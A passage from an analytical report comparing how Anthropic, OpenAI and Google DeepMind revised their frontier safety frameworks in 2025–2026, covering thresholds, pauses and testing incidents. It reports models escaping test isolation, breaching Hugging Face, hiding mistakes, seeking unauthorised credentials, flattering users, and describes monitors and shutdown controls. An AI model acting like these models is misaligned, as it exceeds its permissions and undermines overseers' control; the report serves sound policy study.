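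Supporters of the revision also argue that the old policy gave staff a reason to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold, because admitting that it had could mean enormous expense or a pause. They say removing those consequences should make the company more candid about risk.

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They see three options for a company that cannot build the required safeguards in time. It could pause and fall behind. It could use the exception, and would then be tempted to argue that its own model added little risk. Or it could openly drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last because they think being honest about real constraints is better than keeping a commitment the company won't follow in practice. They also note that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards and now promises to make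 a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar.

Anthropic dropped the commitment but promised to publish more information. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic promises to report whether it meets them and to try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it.

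Anthropic has met some of these goals early. One was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people to find ways around the safeguards. Anthropic aimed to do this by 1 January 2027, with only "moderate confidence" of success. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met the goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers since April. A nonbinding goal can therefore get results, though Anthropic both set this one and judged whether it had met it.

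### The case against it

A pause would have shown the world that Anthropic considered the risk serious, and it might have moved governments to act. Williams and Freund think a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptably high and then justifies releasing the model would get a much weaker reaction. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reports. They argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation.

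The loss of trust may last longer. Some people felt that Anthropic had let its promise look more binding than it was, and they now have less reason to believe its new ones. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, whose crew tied him up so that he could not steer toward the Sirens when he heard them singing. Critics could reply that a binding promise is useful for the same reason, because it holds when a company wants to break it.

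The timing of one threshold's removal is also a problem. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to show how it had dealt with the risk of that model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do in such cases. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Anthropic no longer had to make the detailed argument that the old threshold required, though its Risk Reports cover some of the same material.

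Version 3.0 also dropped the old policy's references to hacking, which Anthropic had listed as an ability to watch but had never given a formal threshold. Williams and Freund found no explanation for this in the text and suggest that the company may have decided hacking was unlikely to be catastrophic. Version 3.4 still has no threshold for it. However, Anthropic's models got out of control during hacking tests later that year.

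### Thresholds that kept moving

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve or reject Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model now reaches it if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes could use the model in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists throughout the process, from designing a weapon to releasing it. The weapon must be able to cause harm on the scale of Covid-19 or worse. The baseline is what the same team could do with the best models of 2023.

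These details give evaluators a more specific standard to test against. Fixing the comparison at 2023 also keeps the standard from weakening as people get used to better models. But replacing a specialist is a demanding test, and a model might help a weapons team a great deal without passing it. For known weapons, Anthropic still asks only whether a model can "significantly help". Anthropic said the new wording better matched the threat that concerned it, and mentioned no attack or near miss.

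Anthropic has had the most trouble with the threshold for AI research. It introduced the threshold in version 2.0, split it in two in version 2.1, replaced it in version 3.0, and reworded it in versions 3.1 and 3.4. The current threshold is met if models become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automated research.

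Version 3.0 referred to squeezing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that models improve twice as fast or that researchers get twice as much done, which is a lower bar. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81.

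In version 3.4, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools doubled the speed of research while progress from other sources slowed by half, leaving the overall pace unchanged. It decided this because the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, and a steady pace might well remain steady. This reading is reasonable, but it also means that a company could come to depend almost entirely on AI for its research without crossing the threshold.

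All this supports Karnofsky's complaint that thresholds are hard to write in advance. It doesn't show that waiting for an incident would have helped, since no one would learn from an accident how to measure the pace of research.

### The testing incidents of 2026

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic had incidents of its own during tests in which it had deliberately removed the models' usual safeguards against hacking. In one case, an outside company's misconfigured test environment let the model reach the internet. The UK AI Security Institute separately reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test.

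Anthropic paused some training and moved teams to security work, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work. According to Fortune (2026), the company also built a system that monitors a model as it works, blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Anthropic had already begun moving about 150 product engineers to security in April, three months before the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI.

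These incidents changed what Anthropic does, but there is no sign that they changed the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic published five versions of the policy in the four and a half months up to 8 July, and apparently none in the five months since. If it had revised the policy in September, people would probably have attributed the change to the incidents.

The policy's new structure partly explains this. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has described most of its safeguards in the Risk Reports, and it promises either to follow those descriptions or to report any important departure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on isolating and monitoring models during training and evaluations. The company can therefore add a lesson from an incident to its next report without changing the policy. This is quicker, but a safeguard that exists only in a report is also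 easier to drop, because changing the policy requires the board's approval.

Anthropic's Usage Policy, which sets out what customers may not do with Claude, is based more closely on experience than the Responsible Scaling Policy is. Its October 2026 revision draws on misuse Anthropic has observed. Everyday misuse gives the company far more cases to learn from than catastrophic risks do. The two policies overlap because catching people who break the Usage Policy is one of the safeguards against weapons.

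### Meeting a threshold on a forecast

In November 2026, while preparing to go public, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the AI research threshold. On 10 November it told them it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

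Outside evidence supported the decision. At Anthropic's invitation, METR had examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

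When Anthropic declared the threshold met, it applied the policy without revising it. The policy allows such a decision because the threshold covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. In that respect it works better than most if-then commitments, which depend on testing a model that already exists.

Crossing the threshold has modest consequences. Anthropic must continue ambitious security projects, keep and analyse records of all its critical development work, and have an outside expert review its Risk Reports on these subjects. The same row of the policy lists much stronger measures, including protection against the company's chief executive misusing a model, but these are recommendations to the industry. Some other duties apply only to a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the threshold. It is unclear whether they apply when the company has crossed it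 but its newest model has not.

Defenders of version 3.0 can point out that, as they predicted, Anthropic admitted to meeting its most serious threshold nine months after it made that admission less burdensome. But companies that sell shares also have to tell investors about important risks, so this legal duty may partly explain the admission.

### The November pause and the policy on pace

Anthropic's public position on slowing down changed within a few months. In mid-August the company said that its most capable models would not require a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In September Amodei wrote that over the previous few months he had become convinced that investing in safety was not enough, partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer.

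On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. The company had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to secure its weights and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour fits human intentions and values). Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Nolan (2026) adds in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

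Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible fear of one had prompted the delay, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. That would make the decision anticipatory. But the company had had its own testing incidents that summer and was under pressure from critics. More than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition of safety groups had just declared that it was not a safe AI lab. Even if no single event caused the delay, the year's incidents could have made it easier to agree on.

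The policy did not require any of this. Version 3.1 had stated explicitly that Anthropic could pause whenever it thought best, and the company did so nine months after dropping its promise to pause. The pause counts against the critics who expected Anthropic never to slow down. It also weakens the forecast behind version 3.0, because Anthropic held back without a guarantee that its competitors would do the same, and its shares rose 15.9% that day. However, one day's share price proves little, and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

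Anthropic will also trial a 14-day wait after it finishes training any model that advances the frontier. During that time it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds this absurdly short. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach the abilities he fears, in which case the waits would total 84 days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and an agreement with China.

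So far these are announcements, which the company could withdraw without editing its framework, but that may change soon. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, hopes to formalise the steps over time, and Anthropic's Roadmap of 19 October set a date for a new policy on the pace of development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports the company's reasoning that rules against releasing dangerous models may not be enough if research moves too fast. The new policy is due around when Anthropic must decide whether to start training its next model.

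## How OpenAI has revised its Preparedness Framework

OpenAI has published two versions of its Preparedness Framework, a beta in December 2023 and version 2 in April 2025. In August 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI announced that it would change the framework again, but it did not appear to have published a third version by early December. So far it has responded to the breach by adding procedures and changing how it trains and tests models, as described in its blog posts.

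### From the beta to version 2

The beta covered four kinds of risk: hacking, persuasion, model autonomy (a model's ability to act and improve itself without people), and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI planned to score each model low, medium, high or critical for each risk, once without safeguards and once with them. It called these levels speculative and expected to refine them.

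| | Beta (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Risks it tracks fully | Hacking, four kinds of weapons, persuasion, autonomy | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Condition for release | A score of medium or lower with safeguards | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Condition for further development | A score of high or lower with safeguards | Security controls for a High model, full safeguards for a Critical one |
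| When to test | Continually, including whenever effective computing power more than doubles | Before release, and during development if forecasts suggest a severe risk |

Version 2 made the release condition depend more on judgment. Under the beta, staff would test the model with its safeguards on and see whether it scored medium or lower. Under version 2, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are good enough. The group can consider who will have access and how OpenAI will monitor them, which a test score doesn't reflect, but outsiders have less to check.

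OpenAI said it wrote version 2 because it expected more capable models, was releasing models more often, and needed automated tests that could keep up. It did not cite an incident. The Decoder noted that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had cut the time it spent on safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's preparedness work, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Automated tests could free experts to study the hardest cases, or could replace those experts. Version 2 allows either, because it requires automated tests before every covered release but leaves the slower expert studies to the Safety Advisory Group's discretion.

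In the beta framework, a model had Critical hacking ability if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", which perhaps no model will ever do. Under Version 2, the model only has to do this for many well-defended critical systems. This tightened the framework, because a model can now reach Critical sooner. Under this definition, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in 2026 because it could exploit many well-protected systems. Astra might also have qualified under the beta, through an alternative criterion about novel attacks that is the same in both versions.

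Version 2 is looser on weapons than the beta. The beta rated a model Critical if it would let anyone make a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Version 2 rates a model that gives this help with biological or chemical weapons only as High, so OpenAI can keep developing it under security controls and needs misuse safeguards only before release. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), does not mention this change.

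### Why persuasion disappeared and partly came back

The beta also had a Critical level for persuasion, which a model would reach if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Version 2 removed the category. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of its risks needed society-wide solutions. The company said it would address them through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

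This is a reasonable way to treat a harm that builds up gradually, since Karnofsky thought that noticing and reacting to such harms might work better than making commitments in advance. But a ban on political campaigning restricts customers, and an investigation starts after somebody has misused the model, so neither requires OpenAI to hold back a model that has become too persuasive, as the beta would have done.

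In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. According to OpenAI, it covers hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, as well as incident response and updates to the document itself. Harmful manipulation is close to the risk that OpenAI had dropped from its Preparedness Framework in 2025.

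OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, but its new Frontier Governance Framework can differ in what it counts as catastrophic. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the new framework covers events that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, a much lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's.

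### If a rival is less careful

Version 2 added a clause that lets OpenAI lower its own requirements for a type of risk if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support this.

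These conditions are stricter than the exception in version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, which could apply when a competitor was only about to pass a threshold, but they would still let OpenAI weaken its safeguards considerably. If a rival's safeguards scored 40 out of 100 and OpenAI's scored 80, OpenAI could lower its score to 41 and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk also gets easier to meet as the world gets more dangerous, because another model adds less risk once attackers can already use a careless company's model.

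One careless developer could lower the minimum safeguards at every company that has adopted a clause like this. The clause does not lead two companies to weaken their safeguards in turn forever, since the company with the better safeguards must keep them stronger than the other's. OpenAI did not rely on the clause when it explained why Astra was safe enough to release.

### Incidents below the framework's threshold

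On 25 April 2025, ten days after releasing version 2 of the framework, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and praised bad ideas, and OpenAI started to withdraw the update within days. The company admitted that some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but said it had released the update because automated tests and trial users' reactions looked good. It promised that such behaviour could block future releases even if nobody could measure it precisely.

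OpenAI responded by changing how it releases models. It left the Preparedness Framework unchanged because the framework covers catastrophic risks. Flattery can hurt people, for example by encouraging someone's delusions, but on a far smaller scale.

A more worrying case in 2026 had the same result. A model designed to work alone for long periods, which OpenAI was letting some staff use, got around restrictions meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company suspended access, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of checking one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged what they missed to be of low severity. It concluded that no fixed set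 of tests can anticipate every behaviour, which is the main argument for learning from use.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July. According to a timeline in Fortune (2026), OpenAI found evidence the same day that its own models were behind the breach at Hugging Face.

### A framework built around releases

While OpenAI was testing several models' hacking ability, the models gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face's systems and to parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal-only research model running with reduced safeguards. CyberScoop reported that only a few staff used that model and that OpenAI never intended to release it.

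Version 2 was poorly suited to a model like this, because most of its protections apply only if OpenAI plans to deploy the model. If a model has High hacking ability, OpenAI must have security controls while developing it and safeguards against misuse before releasing it to outsiders. OpenAI must also have safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour, but only before "large-scale internal deployment". A model that only a few researchers use might never be deployed that widely.

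The framework covers internal agents that greatly advance what AI can do, and the Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases, so OpenAI could have applied it more strictly. But the text did not clearly require full safeguards for a High model in a small internal test. It would have required them for a Critical model, because the safeguards for Critical models apply during development, even if the company doesn't plan a release.

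OpenAI later tested the safeguards that its public products had at the time of the incident and concluded in *Path to Astra* that they would have prevented it. This was the company's own retrospective test, but it suggests OpenAI already knew how to prevent this kind of breach and had not applied the protection where it was needed.

The framework's testing rules made such tests riskier by calling for a version of the model that almost never refuses. That version is good for measuring ability, but it is also the most dangerous one, and it is run before the safeguards for release are in place. The main text of version 2 has no separate rules for containing such a test.

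Version 2 of the framework described the danger fairly accurately fifteen months before the breach. It warned that a model able to hack and to act alone for long periods might get past OpenAI's isolation or monitoring, and so undermine the company's control over every other risk. However, it put long-range autonomy in a research category and postponed the rules for internal use until the subject had matured.

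### The missing monitoring and the early warnings

OpenAI monitored some of its internal work, mainly staff use of its strongest models and its largest runs of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It considered these the riskiest activities because they combined capable models with tools and sensitive systems. OpenAI acknowledged in August that this left gaps in its monitoring, and the model that broke out was in one of them.

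Some of the warnings came well before July. In late May, an internal team noticed that models under test were reaching the open internet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the models got into outside systems besides Hugging Face's.

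Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. A further internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to trace the breach to its own models, and it publicly took responsibility on 21 July.

OpenAI has said that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The Duluth experiment showed that hindsight can make a warning look obvious, but in this case there is a record of what staff saw and decided at the time. The most useful additional evidence would be the number of similar alerts that turned out to be harmless. Letting the test continue was an understandable mistake if the June alert was one of hundreds, but a serious one if such alerts were rare.

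In Version 2, OpenAI already promised that if it found reasonable evidence that its safeguards were not working as expected, it would check the information and review whether the safeguards were sufficient. A model reaching the internet from a test that was supposed to be isolated looks like such evidence. But the clause has no deadline and does not require staff to stop the activity in the meantime, so on-call staff could easily treat an alert as a technical matter. They needed a short rule that specified who must stop which activity, and how soon.

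There was also some disagreement about how foreseeable the breach was. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that many security experts thought basic security controls could have prevented this and similar incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told them that the company had lacked sufficient controls and that its models had improved faster than it expected. If the experts are right, OpenAI could have prevented the breach with ordinary precautions, without accurately forecasting what its models would do.

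### Two triggers within three weeks

On 7 August, less than three weeks after OpenAI took responsibility for the breach, it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the breach, but it responded to the breach and the Astra finding at the same time and often discussed them together.

OpenAI had been preparing for stronger hacking abilities for months. Its models' scores on capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text, rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that the company began planning in December as though new models could reach the High level. In February 2026, OpenAI deployed the first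 model it treated as High for hacking. It did not need to revise the framework to take these steps, because the threshold already defined the abilities it had to prepare for.

Fortune (2026) reports that the breach led OpenAI to pause some training, and that the early evidence about Astra led to further security restrictions.

Right after the breach, OpenAI stopped running its strongest models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. It now requires the new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High. The Astra finding alone would probably not have led to this, because version 2's strict rules for development apply only to Critical models.

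In response to the Astra finding, OpenAI paused any work on the model that did not meet tighter security requirements and began to monitor every use of it with tools, including ordinary internal use. For the release, OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at first. Without the threshold, OpenAI might have treated Astra as a somewhat stronger version of its earlier models. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a leading company publicly slowed a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

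So the threshold led to stronger safeguards for one model, and the incident exposed a weakness that affected many models. These effects are not completely independent. The breach may have made OpenAI's leaders quicker to accept burdensome restrictions on Astra, and staff who had just seen models break out may have been more willing to say they could not rule out a Critical ability.

OpenAI also used the incident to test Astra. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which the breach had happened and checked whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

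It is less clear whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified the safeguards. In August it paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as the slowdown the framework required. OpenAI could argue that it was specifying the safeguards as it went, and that it had not yet confirmed that Astra had Critical capability. A stricter reader could reply that OpenAI only slowed development when it had promised to halt it. By 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, the company had rated Astra Critical, written the safeguards and judged them sufficient for release.

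OpenAI had also expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but version 2 was still in force when Astra reached it.

### The response from August to November

On 18 August OpenAI described its new monitoring and promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, a change that Constantin reported as a rewrite. Classifiers now inspect a model's internal activity at every token (roughly, a piece of a word) it produces, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the monitoring flagging worrying activity. In the most serious cases, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false; otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. This is much closer to the rule that on-call staff lacked in June.

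The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. If running those models costs $1 billion a year, the monitoring costs $200 million. Under the guesses in the second row of the earlier break-even table, which include a 10% chance that the danger is real, the monitoring breaks even if a harmful event would cost about $67 billion. At a 1% chance, the break-even figure is $667 billion. After a breach has shown that the danger is real, it falls to about $6.7 billion. A company that badly underestimated its models could therefore have thought the monitoring wasn't worth the money in June, then found it well worth the money in August.

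OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning stayed on hold until 28 August, when the company restarted it under the new requirements.

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October. Fried and Sabin report that models had concealed mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, put files on the public internet, or communicated between training environments that were supposed to be separate. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta had also admitted to incidents, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

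With the six incidents came a procedure for disclosing future ones. Any employee can report a suspected case to the safety and alignment teams, who sort it into one of three groups:

- OpenAI will publish a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days.
- A case that needs a minor investigation will take up to 12 business days.
- A complex case, usually one involving other companies, will take longer.

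OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, though security and legal obligations can delay the details. Employees who think the company should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leaders if colleagues overrule them.

Under the procedure, some of the six incidents would have become public months earlier. But a repeat of the Hugging Face breach that led to the procedure would probably fall into the slowest group, which has no fixed deadline. OpenAI also decides for itself what counts as an incident, whereas in aviation, pilots can report incidents to NASA. Chen said the company acted voluntarily because the industry had no explicit standards for disclosure.

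OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September. A safety case, already used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. OpenAI now thinks companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It regards full safety cases as a goal to work toward, because each new level of ability can bring behaviour that nobody has studied. The paper's guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff operate them and how to investigate incidents.

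This would be a large change to the framework, because Version 2 is mostly for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. A safety case for training would address whether it is safe enough to keep developing. These are only initial guidelines, and OpenAI wrote that it was still working on a framework to codify them.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and external release. OpenAI trains models in environments without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if its monitoring detects that a model has got online. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. This helps only if staff decide to use the cut-off, and those on call in June did not.

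### What has changed in the framework itself

The table classifies the versions of the Preparedness Framework and the main changes OpenAI made outside it. Only the April 2025 row describes a revision of the framework.

| Date | Change | Prompt | Type | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Version 2 | Forecast of stronger models, faster releases, experience | Anticipatory | Mixed: Critical hacking easier to reach, persuasion and parts of autonomy dropped from full tracking |
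| Spring 2025 | New release checks after the GPT-4o update | Product incident | Incident-driven | Tightened practice |
| May 2026 | Frontier Governance Framework | New laws | Neither | Added duties in a separate document |
| 7 August 2026 | Extra restrictions on Astra | Test result | Anticipatory | Applied an existing threshold |
| 18 August 2026 | Wider monitoring, promise of a new framework | Incident and test result | Both | Tightened practice |
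| 16 September 2026 | Disclosure procedure | Incidents | Incident-driven | Tightened practice |
| 28 September 2026 | Guidelines for safety cases | Incidents and forecast of stronger models | Both | Tightened expectations, not yet codified |
| 18 November 2026 | Account of safeguards by stage | None clearly stated | Unclear | Mostly described existing practice |

OpenAI was probably right to improve its controls before rewriting the document, since changing the text would not have helped contain a model in July. But more than three months after it promised a revision, some of its most important safeguards were still in blog posts, which are as easy to abandon as Anthropic's announcements. Because the framework has not changed, there is no redline to read, and readers have to compare version 2 with several posts to work out which statements are promises and which only describe what OpenAI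 was doing at the time.

One possible advantage of the delay is that OpenAI can see which of its emergency measures work before making them permanent. A framework written in the last week of July might also have dealt only with hacking tests. To benefit from the delay, OpenAI would need to publish what it learns, including which measures it drops and why. In its first statement on the breach, OpenAI (2026) promised a review overseen by its board's Safety and Security Committee. It later brought in METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, to assess how the models had behaved. Their findings could give outsiders an independent basis for judging the next version of the framework.

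### Who does the preparedness work

It is also unclear who will write that version. The beta gave the daily work to a dedicated Preparedness team, which would run evaluations, forecast risks, organise safety drills and report to the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI disputes the Financial Times report that it disbanded this team in July, soon after the breach. The newspaper said senior staff in existing teams had taken over the team's duties.

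A spokesperson told Constantin that OpenAI had research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Constantin, who had first repeated the story without asking OpenAI for comment, noted that both the newspaper and OpenAI described work divided by subject among senior staff, so the dispute is largely about whether those people still make up a team.

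Dividing the work could help if each leader knows the subject better than a central team would, but a danger that crosses subjects may have no clear owner. The July breach combined hacking ability with long-range autonomy, and none of the three areas the spokesperson listed clearly covers the second. Jain could take responsibility for both, and OpenAI could state this in a new version of the framework.

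## How Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have revised their frameworks

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, explain their revisions in less detail than Anthropic and OpenAI do, so readers have to rely more on comparing the old and new texts. Comparing them shows that xAI added one clause after another company's incident, and that two revisions removed wording about learning from incidents.

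### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions, dated May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The company's capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, mark the point at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind released version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, which added measures against deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policies, mentions ways to detect and monitor such deception. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) described it as a theoretical problem, so Google DeepMind made this revision in anticipation of incidents.

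Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its framework. A model reaches this threshold if someone could misuse it to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) bases the change on Google's own research into how AI manipulates people, and mentions lessons from using earlier versions but no incident. OpenAI, by contrast, had dropped persuasion from its framework five months earlier.

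Version 3.0 also addressed models that might stop their operators from redirecting them or shutting them down. Google DeepMind had previously reviewed a safety case only before releasing a model that had reached a threshold. It now promised to do so before large-scale internal use as well, if the model could greatly speed up AI research. It made this promise ten months before the Hugging Face breach, but the promise, like OpenAI's framework, might not have covered a research model with only a few users. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also called its thresholds for misaligned models "exploratory" and tied no decisions about acceptable risk to them.

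Other parts of version 3.0 were weaker, as *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* shows by setting old and new clauses side by side:

- Version 2.0 gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of dangerous acceleration in AI research. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates".
- Google DeepMind had promised that it "will" update its safety cases through further testing. It now "may" do so.
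- It had named three internal councils that oversaw the framework, and replaced them with an "appropriate governance function".
- It can now justify a release partly by how little risk the model adds compared with competitors' models.
- Its monitoring of released models was to draw on misuse incidents and attempts, among other evidence. Version 3.0 mentions only "post-market monitoring".

Google DeepMind may still study every misuse incident, but outsiders can no longer hold it to a promise to do so.

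Version 3.1 mostly tightened the framework. It introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which cover "significant" harm and so apply before a model could cause severe harm. In a post that Google updated in April 2026, Flynn and colleagues explain that these levels should help the company spot less extreme risks sooner. The two levels so far are for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation to undermine human control.

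*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a GovAI staff member, considers the stealth level arguably the more important but finds it vague. A model reaches this level when significant damage to human control "cannot be ruled out", and Google DeepMind doesn't explain which tests would determine that. The analyst also criticizes the new governance section for not saying who can block a release.

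The analyst is more positive about security. For models that people could misuse to cause severe harm, Google DeepMind now recommends background checks for staff with sensitive access, a team for insider threats, and round-the-clock incident response. Anthropic had narrowed its protection against insiders a year earlier, so the companies diverged on this too.

Version 3.1 still appears to be current. In September, Rijo (2026) described the same features in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses a new model against both the critical and tracked levels for weapons. Google DeepMind has revised its framework every 233 days on average, so a new version would be due in early December 2026 even without the Hugging Face breach.

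### Meta

Meta's original Frontier AI Framework covered hacking and chemical and biological weapons. AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025) dates the original to 3 February 2025, the day before Google DeepMind's version 2.0. The dates are probably close because companies that made the Seoul promise had agreed to publish frameworks by the Paris summit the following week, not because the companies were copying each other.

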